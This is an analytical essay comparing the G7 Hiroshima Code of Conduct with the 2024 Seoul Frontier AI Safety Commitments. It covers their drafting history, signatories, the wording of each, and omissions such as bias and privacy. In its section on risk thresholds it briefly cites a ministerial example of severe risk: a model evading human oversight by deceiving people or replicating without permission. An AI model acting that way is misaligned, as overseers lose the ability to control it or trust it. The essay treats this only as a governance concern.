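# What the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments add to the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

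## The two documents and how they came about

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, or Hiroshima Code, is a voluntary code that the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies issued on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems, from testing for dangerous capabilities to watermarking generated content. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a policy on severe risks, to set in advance the level of risk it would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level.

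Less than seven months separate the two texts. They share a good deal of vocabulary, and the British government had a hand in both.

### From Hiroshima to Paris

The Hiroshima Code began as an item in a summit communiqué. On 20 May 2023 the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) and to hold its discussions before the end of the year. They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics. The list was left open, but it did not mention weapons or loss of control. On 7 September the ministers met by video for an hour, with Japan as chair. According to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they agreed that a code of conduct for AI developers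 was urgent and had a basic outline of one.

Britain was meanwhile preparing a summit on a narrower subject, "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On 27 October, three days before the Code came out, it published a menu of nine safety practices, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, commits to particular safeguards at each level, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not in place. The government presented the menu as a description of what some companies were doing or considering, not as mandatory policy. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published their own safety policies the same day at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading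 frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). So a G7 government had already published the idea that most sets the Seoul commitments apart when the G7 leaders issued a Code with no thresholds.

In their statement of 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Code, called on developers to commit to applying it, and looked forward to the British summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities. Companies made no promises in the declaration. In a separate statement of 2 November, ten countries, the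 EU and a group of leading developers recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models (UK Government, 2023). Every developer in that group, or its parent company, later signed the Seoul Commitments.

The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. The UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said they built on Bletchley, the voluntary commitments that companies had made in the United States, and the Hiroshima Code. It described the spread of companies as new, with one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates.

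The Seoul text gave signatories until the next summit, in France, to publish their policies, but set no calendar date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the deadline at 10 February 2025, the day the Paris AI Action Summit opened. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined three days before the summit, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported, bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

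CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the Paris summit as focused on investment and adoption, and says safety had moved to the side events. Many of the signatories had met their commitments by then, but they used the summit to launch products, and none of them presented its policy there.

### The structure of the Hiroshima Code

The Code has a preamble followed by the eleven actions. In the preamble the G7 describes the Code as voluntary guidance, opens it to universities, civil society and public bodies as well as companies, and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. The Code is also something of a stopgap until governments work out more lasting rules. In one sentence of the preamble the G7 goes beyond good practice by saying that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that, among other things, facilitate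 terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety.

The actions, in shortened form, are these:

1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
4. Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
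5. Develop, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Provide ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on risks and to effective mitigation.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards.
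11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Each of these comes with some paragraphs of detail. The first has the most, because it lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they test their systems. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models, as well as bias, privacy violations and disinformation. The G7 did not set a point at which the required response changes from "mitigate" to something stronger. Organisations are to act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and they judge for themselves what that means.

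The G7 called the Code a living document and promised to update it as needed. It has changed little, if at all. *Documents of Achievement*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, still includes the Code as a major part of a wider G7 policy framework, with the original preamble and the same detailed guidance.

### The structure of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is less than half as long as the Hiroshima Code. An online archive of AI policy documents holds a plain-text copy from September 2024, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text starts with the names of the companies and their general undertaking to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, in line with the commitments, and to demonstrate this by publishing a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit. The companies reserved the right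 to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

The next paragraph lists eight "current best practices", including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), labelling of AI-generated content and research on societal risks. Most of these resemble items in the list above.

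The numbered commitments come after that, under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively:

- **I.** Assess a model's risks across its lifecycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has breached them.
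- **III.** Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is accountability:

- **VI.** Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources.

The third is transparency towards outsiders:

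- **VII.** Publish how the company is implementing I–VI, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
- **VIII.** Explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The text ends with a few definitions. They cover "frontier AI" and "home governments", and they allow a company to define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

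If any one of the Code's eleven actions were removed, the other ten would still make sense. Commitments I to IV, by contrast, are more like the steps of a procedure. The assessment in I shows whether a model has reached a threshold from II, the mitigations in III are meant to keep it below that threshold, and IV applies when they fail. III and IV would therefore have little content without the thresholds in II.

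That procedure closely resembles the "responsible capability scaling" in the UK Government's paper of October 2023, which also starts with risk assessment, then moves to thresholds set in advance, mitigations, and preparations for a pause. The two definitions of frontier AI are also nearly word for word the same. Most of the Seoul text's numbered commitments therefore seem to come from the British paper, while its paragraph of best practices seems to draw on the Hiroshima Code and the American commitments.

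### Risk, mitigation and threshold

The example of a ferry company helps explain the terms in commitments I to IV. Late arrivals and seasick passengers are a nuisance, but capsizing with everyone aboard is a *severe risk*. Chaining down the cars, taking fewer passengers and fitting stabilisers are *mitigations*, which make capsizing less likely. The danger that remains after them is the *residual risk*. Before the season starts, the company sets a *threshold*, the point at which the danger would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Its *safety framework* is the published document that covers how the crew measures the danger, where the thresholds lie, what the crew does when conditions approach them and who makes the decision. The company does not run the ferry if no precaution can bring the residual risk below the threshold.

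The *International AI Safety Report (2025)*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, describes safety frameworks as accounts of the tests and mitigations that developers intend to apply as their models become more capable. A mitigation might be a filter on a model's outputs or better protection of its weights against theft.

AI companies mostly judge danger by what a model can do, which is easier to measure than the probability of harm and rises and falls with the danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines capability thresholds as descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do to pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Companies then compare their test results with these descriptions.

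The Seoul text does not define "severe risk". The nearest thing to a definition is in a statement issued a day later by ministers of 27 countries and the EU, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers gave two examples: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

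The commitments also use "threshold" in two senses. In commitment II, it is the level at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, so it works as an alarm. In commitment IV, the company compares the risk that remains after mitigation with the same threshold, so it works as a limit. A wave height can serve only as the alarm, because chaining down the cars on a ferry reduces the risk without lowering the waves.

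The ferry comparison is too favourable to AI companies in two respects. Ferry operators have long accident records to learn from, and a regulator usually sets their limits. AI companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and test for them with methods that are still new. The UK Government conceded in 2023 that no fixed set of tests was likely to detect all the identified risks reliably enough.

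### Two voluntary texts side by side

As written, both texts are voluntary and carry no penalties. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK Government's press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

The governments in Seoul did not treat the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a successor to the Hiroshima Code. On the day the companies made the Commitments, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The ten countries were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. In the Declaration's third paragraph, as the Australian Government reproduces it, the leaders undertook to keep supporting work to put the Hiroshima Code into practice. In the next sentence they recognised the particular responsibility of frontier developers and noted the Commitments,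 a term diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

That one verb is weak evidence, because governments tend to be cautious about endorsing promises made by others, and the commitments were made by companies, whereas the Code was the G7's own work. The ministers' statement of the following day is also evidence against reading much into the verb. It names neither text, but in it the ministers took up the central idea of the Seoul commitments and planned to work with companies on identifying thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to follow before the French summit. They evidently thought the Code had left this work unfinished.

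In the Paris statement of February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the participants acknowledged the Hiroshima Process in one paragraph and noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul in another. Neither Britain, which had announced the Seoul commitments, nor the United States signed the statement. The G7 continued with its own process. When its digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, described the Hiroshima Process as the backbone of the group's commitments on AI safety.

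The Seoul commitments exist alongside the Code. The signatories may have accepted a new obligation not to build or release a model if they cannot keep its risk below a level they set beforehand. Or they may have restated, for a smaller set of firms, what the G7 had already asked of everyone who develops advanced AI. Which reading does the wording support, and which fits what the companies later did?

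## Who each text addresses and how firmly it speaks

The G7 addressed the Hiroshima Code to any organisation that develops the most advanced AI systems, without naming any, while the Seoul text starts with a list of its signatories. On paper, all of these signatories also fall under the Code, as they should if the Seoul commitments restate it for a smaller set of firms.

A government can easily address a text to the whole world. The Code's wording covers a developer in China or the United Arab Emirates that has never agreed to it. It is fairer to compare the Seoul signatories with the organisations that have put their own names to the Code.

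### The two lists of names

The Code had no list of signatories, so a company that supported it in 2023 had to do so on its own initiative. Inflection AI, an American developer, did this when the Code came out. It copied all eleven actions into *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* and added "we support them all". It signed the Seoul commitments the following May.

Since February 2025 there has been a more formal route. Organisations can report on how they apply the eleven actions to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes the reports. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories were among them:

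| Home country | Seoul signatories | Of these, reported under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Canada | Cohere | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI | none |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| China | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | none |
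| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |

Amazon's only report dates from 2025. Mistral may still join the six. In May, the OECD (2026) listed it among more than fifty organisations that had pledged to report under a revised version of the scheme, but its report had not appeared six months later.

The other 38 organisations on the OECD's list have not signed the Seoul commitments. Nearly half of all 44 are Japanese or French, and many are far from the frontier, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme is now open to organisations that develop, provide or deploy advanced AI.

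The Seoul signatories are fewer, but not all of them actively support the Code. Fourteen of the twenty have filed nothing under it, and seven of those, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia, have their headquarters in G7 countries. The list of reports understates support for the Code, since Inflection endorsed it but never reported. Some companies may also be unable to report, because OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* restricts the scheme to organisations in eligible jurisdictions.

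### Signatories outside the G7, and the companies that stayed out

Seven signatories are based outside the G7, five of them in China or the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies took part, given the strength of the two countries' industries and their governments' different approaches to regulation.

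Support for the Code has also spread beyond the G7, but mostly among governments. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Japan's prime minister launched a "Friends Group" for the Hiroshima Process on 2 May 2024 with the support of 49 countries and regions. There is also a Partners' Community for organisations. Ten joined in October 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, including CAIDP, a civil society group that works on AI policy. A government that joins the Friends Group makes no promise on behalf of the companies in its territory.

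The largest gaps in the Seoul list are also in China. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance never signed. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest.

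In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including the four just named, signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under a state-backed industry alliance. Much of it resembles the Seoul text, some of it word for word. The companies promised red-teaming, openness about what their models can do, and internal structures for safety. They also promised safeguards for open-source releases, which the Seoul signatories did not. The pledge omits the Seoul text's red lines. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted to show that it was embracing AI, may have found them too restrictive.

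The Chinese pledge therefore resembles Seoul's paragraph of best practices, and through it the Hiroshima Code, more than Seoul's numbered commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five more companies signed a revised version in July 2025. The revision added a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", but that promise does not amount to a threshold.

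The list of Seoul signatories has hardly changed. By June 2026 the UK Government's page for the commitments had recorded one revision, the addition of four companies just before the Paris summit, and there is no sign of a new signatory since. Governments and others have instead gathered signatories for new pledges. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced voluntary "frontier AI commitments" which, TIME noted, made no overt mention of earlier summits' work on AI risks. In September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten for "human-centred" AI, followed in December and grew out of a meeting with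 King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among those who agreed to them. All seven companies named here as backing the September and December pledges had already signed the Seoul commitments.

### Which models and which risks

Both texts address developers of the most advanced AI, but only the Seoul Commitments give a way to tell which systems qualify. The G7 Code of Conduct refers to "the most advanced AI systems" without saying how advanced a system must be. The Seoul Commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. A sentence near the end of the text archived by AGORA also limits every reference to a model in the commitments to frontier models.

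A hypothetical company with two hundred employees has trained a language model that drafts contracts, writes decent code, and performs about as well as the best models of eighteen months ago.

In practice nobody is likely to exclude the company, although a strict reader of the Code could argue that its model is not one of the most advanced systems. Mid-sized developers such as AI21 Labs in Israel and Preferred Networks in Japan were among the first to report, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. If the company endorses the Code, all eleven actions apply to its model, in proportion to the risks. The company should test for bias as well as for help with weapons, publish what the model can and cannot do, and look after its training data.

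Now suppose the company had signed the Seoul commitments instead. Its model does not match the best ones, so the commitments do not apply to it, and the company has no thresholds to set for it and no duty to stop. The company might not even have to publish a safety framework, since the framework is meant to show how a signatory handles its frontier models, and this company has none. METR, which tracks these policies, has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, presumably with such developers in mind.

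Limiting the Seoul commitments to frontier models is sensible because new dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the most capable models, so a promise from the leading companies catches them early and spares everyone else the expense. But "frontier" describes how a model ranks against others, which is a poor guide to danger once better models exist. If the best models of eighteen months ago could already give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the invented company's model probably can too. The Seoul commitments don't cover it only because other models have since become better. The Code lists biological weapons among the risks to test for, whatever the model's rank, so the older text is more demanding for this company. The Seoul signatories also did not specify when to compare models, which matters because a model that led the field on release may trail it a year later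 and still have just as many users.

The range of risks differs as well. The Code's list runs from weapons to breaches of privacy, whereas the Seoul signatories promised frameworks and thresholds for severe risks. The Seoul text does cover some other risks, since commitment I applies to a model's risks in general and the best practices include research on societal risks. Not every signatory saw severe risks as the priority. In the UK Government's press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns". His examples were disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, which would all fit better in the Code than in a document about intolerable risk.

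### "Should" and "will"

The G7 phrased most of the Code as a request. Its leaders "call on" organisations to follow the actions, and mostly wrote "should" or "are encouraged to" in the details. The language is softest under the last two actions, on technical standards and data, where nearly everything is encouragement, including the safeguards for copyrighted material.

Four sentences in the Code are firmer. Under the first action, organisations "commit" to pay attention to the listed risks and to work with others on mitigating them. Under the eighth, they commit to research and to investment in mitigation tools. No organisation had committed to anything when the G7 published these sentences, and the G7 cannot make promises for others, so they make sense only once an organisation adopts the Code as its own. Inflection AI read the Code that way, writing that it "commits us" to high standards.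 The wording may also come from the promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023, since Inflection described the Code as building on them.

In the Seoul text, the companies themselves make the promises. They "undertake" to develop frontier AI responsibly, say they "will" do what items I to VIII describe, and "commit" not to build or release a model in the extreme case. The firmer wording is easiest to see where the two texts cover almost the same content. The G7 wrote that organisations "are encouraged to consider" measures such as bounties or contests to get outsiders to find and report weaknesses, while the Seoul signatories affirmed their commitment to give outsiders an incentive to do so. For testing before release, the Seoul text uses "will" where the G7 text uses "should".

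The firmer verbs still leave the companies plenty of room for judgement. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in a short text, and commitment VIII adds "if at all". In the first sentence of commitment IV, the companies firmly promise only to set out the processes they "intend to follow".

### What a named promise adds

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct calls on all organizations developing advanced AI systems to follow it, while the Seoul Commitments name the companies that have agreed to them. Neither text is legally binding, but a company named in the Seoul Commitments that fails to meet them cannot claim it never agreed to do so.

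The Seoul commitments name the companies that signed and give them a deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* can therefore cover all twenty signatories and name those that have not published one. Nobody could have drawn up such a list from the Code alone, because it did not record a promise by any organisation to do anything by a set date. When the companies signed the Seoul commitments, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted in the UK Government's press release that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

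However, naming the companies that make a commitment only lets journalists count those that haven't kept it. It does not oblige any company to comply. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to give access to their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, the month before the Seoul summit, three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

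The OECD's list has since given the Code something like its own roster of signatories. Under the rules of its pilot, the OECD lists organisations that commit to the Code and complete a report, and it may remove any that act inconsistently with what they reported. This narrows the gap with Seoul for the organisations that take part, but the text they commit to still mostly uses "should", and the OECD does not certify that they comply.

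A shared promise may also matter between competitors, because a company that delays a dangerous model loses less if its rivals have promised to do the same. Each company that signs makes the promise a little easier for the others to keep, and each important company that doesn't sign makes it harder. In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* described DeepSeek as planning to at least double the size of all its departments, and Zhipu as having closed the gap with the top American models. Both want to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities. Zhipu has promised to stop if it cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, while DeepSeek has promised to test its models and fix what it finds. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities,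 but it has not published the results.

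## What Seoul repeats from Hiroshima and what it leaves out

Each of the eight "current best practices" that the companies affirmed in Seoul has a counterpart in the G7's Hiroshima Code, often in nearly the same words. The table lists the practices in their Seoul order, as AGORA reproduces it, each next to the action in the Code that it most resembles.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima Code | Action |
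|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats | "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming, for seven kinds of risk | 1 |
| Information sharing | "work toward information sharing" | "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | 4 |
| Security | "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights | "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | 6 |
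| Vulnerabilities | "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | "third-party and user discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | 2 |
| AI-generated content | mechanisms that let users "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | techniques that let users "identify AI-generated content" | 7 |
| Public reporting | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | 3 |
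| Research | "prioritize research on societal risks" | "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" | 8 |
| Benefits | "help address the world's greatest challenges" | "address the world's greatest challenges", notably climate, health and education | 9 |

On public reporting, the two phrases differ by one comma.

Seoul's Commitments I, III and V deal with risk assessment, mitigation and standards, as do Hiroshima's Actions 1, 6 and 10. Commitments VI and VII, on internal governance and openness about it, overlap with Action 5, under which organisations disclose their risk management policies. The remaining commitments cover thresholds (II), a promise to stop (IV) and an explanation of outsiders' role (VIII), though the G7 had already written in its preamble that some systems were "not acceptable". In the UK Government's press release, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general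 counsel, described the Seoul commitments as in many ways the "culmination of a multi-year effort" to establish global norms.

### A common source in Washington

The order of the eight items suggests that the drafters in Seoul worked from the eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023, not from the Code. The Seoul list follows those commitments from first to last, whereas by the Code's numbering it runs 1, 4, 6, 2, 7, 3, 8, 9. The third item in the Seoul list repeats, in the same words, the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The fourth changes "incent" to "incentivize". Only the last item is closer to the Code, with "the world's greatest challenges" where the White House document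 has "society's greatest challenges".

The G7 also used the American document. The Seoul list shortens its headings, while the Code takes much of its detail from the explanations under them. Both the White House and the G7 wanted developers to test whether a model could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons. Both warned about cyber capabilities while "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". They asked for an insider threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and for "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. The G7's additions included nuclear risks, critical infrastructure and models that train other models.

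The dates make it fairly clear that the Code and the Seoul commitments borrowed from the White House text, which came out three months before the Code and ten months before the Seoul commitments. In September, the G7's ministers still had only an outline of a code. The American government also wanted its text to influence other countries. It promised in the same document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and hoped the commitments would "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. The accompanying fact sheet, AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists twenty governments that the American government had already consulted, including every other G7 member and South Korea. Some of the ideas may therefore have come from Tokyo or London, but the wording appeared in Washington first. Inflection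 AI, which had signed the American commitments, welcomed the Code for ensuring that those commitments "operate not just in the US but globally".

The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Code both drew on an earlier text, so the overlap in the table is weak evidence that the commitments restate the Code in particular. The overlap is still good evidence that the Seoul paragraph of best practices was not new, since most of its wording was ten months old.

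*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) counts nine Seoul signatories that had already made the White House commitments. Nvidia, which had also made them, became the tenth when it joined the Seoul commitments in 2025. For these ten, the paragraph repeated an existing promise. It added something for the other ten, including Samsung, Mistral, xAI and the three Chinese companies, which had not signed the White House text. That text was also practical to copy because more than half of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had already accepted its wording.

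The Seoul version covers slightly more models than the companies' July 2023 promises, which applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That limit excluded a model that only matched GPT-4, which the Seoul definition would have included.

### What each text added to the American one

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023), published two weeks before the Code, compared the White House commitments with how organisations manage cybersecurity risk. It found three gaps. The companies had not promised governance practices that encourage a culture of risk management. They had no review before deployment whose outcome depended on their risk assessments. And they had promised little about monitoring and responding to incidents after deployment.

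The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments both cover governance, in Action 5 and commitment VI respectively. The Hiroshima Code calls for tests that would "inform action", but does not connect particular results to particular decisions. Commitments I to IV of the Seoul text connect test results to the decision whether to proceed. The Seoul Commitments do not mention incidents, which the Hiroshima Code covers, along with monitoring, in Actions 2 and 4.

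In its October 2023 paper, the UK Government said that many leading companies had committed to six of the paper's nine safety practices that July. It treated responsible capability scaling separately, and called it "a new framework" in a press release the same day. The other two practices it suggested were preventing and monitoring misuse, and controlling training data. The Seoul commitments include the July practices and the scaling procedure, but don't make either of the last two a separate commitment. The Hiroshima Code includes provisions on both, in Actions 2 and 11.

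### Commitments I, III and V against Actions 1, 6 and 10

Commitment I and Action 1 both provide for risk assessment across a model's lifecycle, including testing before release and a role for independent outsiders. The Seoul signatories were more exact about timing. They promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", whereas the G7 referred to "several checkpoints" and singled out the one before deployment. The UK Government's paper explains how to assess a model that does not exist yet. A developer can test earlier or similar models, see how their dangerous capabilities grow with size, and use the results to judge the next one. Early assessment is useful because a trained model can cause harm before release if somebody steals or leaks it.

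The signatories also agreed that assessments should consider how well mitigations work and, as appropriate, what evaluators from their home governments find. But they left out the Code's advice to test in secure environments and its request for records that make datasets and decisions traceable. They also left out its list of seven kinds of risk, so the Code gives developers more guidance on what to test for.

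Seoul compares more favourably on mitigation. Suppose a model gives testers useful advice on making a pathogen more contagious, and its developer adds a filter that stops half of those answers. Under Action 1, the developer can argue that the filter is an "appropriate" mitigation. Under commitment III, it has to explain how its mitigations will keep the risk within a threshold it has set, which a filter that misses half the answers probably won't do. Seoul is more precise here, but only because of the threshold in commitment II.

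Both texts use the phrase "robust security controls", but Seoul's commitment III mentions them only for unreleased model weights. Hiroshima's Action 6 also covers algorithms, servers and datasets, and calls for regular reviews of security measures. The G7 asked organisations to implement these controls, while in commitment III the companies promised only to "articulate" how they would identify and implement theirs. Any duty to act on that explanation has to come from other commitments, chiefly IV and VI.

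Commitment V is partly firmer than Action 10 and partly weaker. The companies said they "will contribute to and take into account" best practice, international standards and science, whereas the G7 only encouraged organisations to help develop standards and, where appropriate, to use them. But a company can take a standard into account and then decide against it, so the Seoul wording is hardly stronger on the use of standards. It is also limited to identifying, assessing and mitigating risk, while Action 10 extends to watermarking, cybersecurity and public reporting. Commitment V adds a promise to keep checking whether mitigations are still adequate and to find more if they are not. For example, a filter may stop working once users learn how to get around it.

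### What Seoul leaves out

The Seoul text shortens the headings of the American commitments of July 2023, and these cuts are the best clue to its priorities. In the American commitments, companies promised public reports, "including discussion of societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias", and research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". The Seoul text repeats both promises but drops the wording from "including" onward. As a result, the words bias, discrimination and privacy do not appear anywhere in it. The scope of red-teaming similarly changed from "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" to "severe and novel threats".

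The Hiroshima Code covers bias, human rights and democratic values more fully than the Seoul text. It addresses bias in Actions 1, 3, 8 and 11. Its preamble and several of its actions mention human rights and democratic values, and the preamble refers companies to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. The Seoul text mentions neither human rights nor democracy.

Suppose employers use a signatory's frontier model to screen job applications, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. Under the Code, the company should test for this bias, discuss it in its public reports, and check whether the training data caused it. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should assess the model's risks, which arguably include this one, and prioritize research on societal risks. It has made no specific promise to reduce the bias, because the mitigations in commitment III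 are meant to keep risks within the thresholds, which are for severe risks.

Action 11 has no counterpart in the Seoul commitments. There the G7 encouraged developers to manage data quality, stop models from divulging confidential information, and respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Most of these omissions are to be expected in a text about severe risks, but data can matter for those risks too. In its paper, the UK Government had suggested auditing training data and removing material likely to make a model more dangerous. The G7 did not ask for that either, since its main concern in Action 11 was bias and rights, but the Seoul signatories did not make any promise about input data.

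The focus on severe risk does less to explain why the Seoul commitments cover incidents so briefly. Under Actions 2 and 4 of the Code, developers should watch for incidents and misuse after release, keep records of reported incidents, and share what they learn with other companies, governments and the public. The Seoul signatories undertook to "work toward information sharing", without specifying what information or with whom. Yet seven months earlier, a British government paper had proposed that developers report near-misses as well as actual harm, including which models were involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. If a company's safeguards failed and its model almost helped someone build a weapon, its competitors would want to know, and they might well reconsider their own thresholds.

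The Code itself offers fairly little on the subjects that Seoul dropped. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that the Code never mentions gender and does not explicitly call for diversity in the teams that build AI. It addresses equality only in general terms such as fairness, human rights and non-discrimination. Although the Seoul commitments left these subjects out, data protection and copyright law still applied to the companies, as did any promises they had made at the White House.

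The simpler explanation for the omission of democratic values, bias and privacy is that the British government had wanted to concentrate on frontier AI since before the Bletchley summit. Omitting democratic values may have made the text easier to sign for companies in China and the United Arab Emirates, but this is a guess and would not explain the other two omissions.

The Seoul text therefore covers fewer kinds of harm than the Code, but goes into more detail about what a company should do about the severe ones. Calling it a restatement is misleading both because it adds this detail and because a company that did everything it promised in Seoul could still ignore a good part of the Code.

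### Do matching words carry the same force?

Someone who thinks Seoul was a real advance could fairly object that the table above shows that the two texts cover the same subjects, but not that they bind anyone to the same degree. The same wording can be a request in one document and an agreement in another, and only the Seoul text came with signatures.

Companies had already signed nearly the same list in 2023, so how much a signature adds to this wording can partly be tested. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of sixteen companies had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

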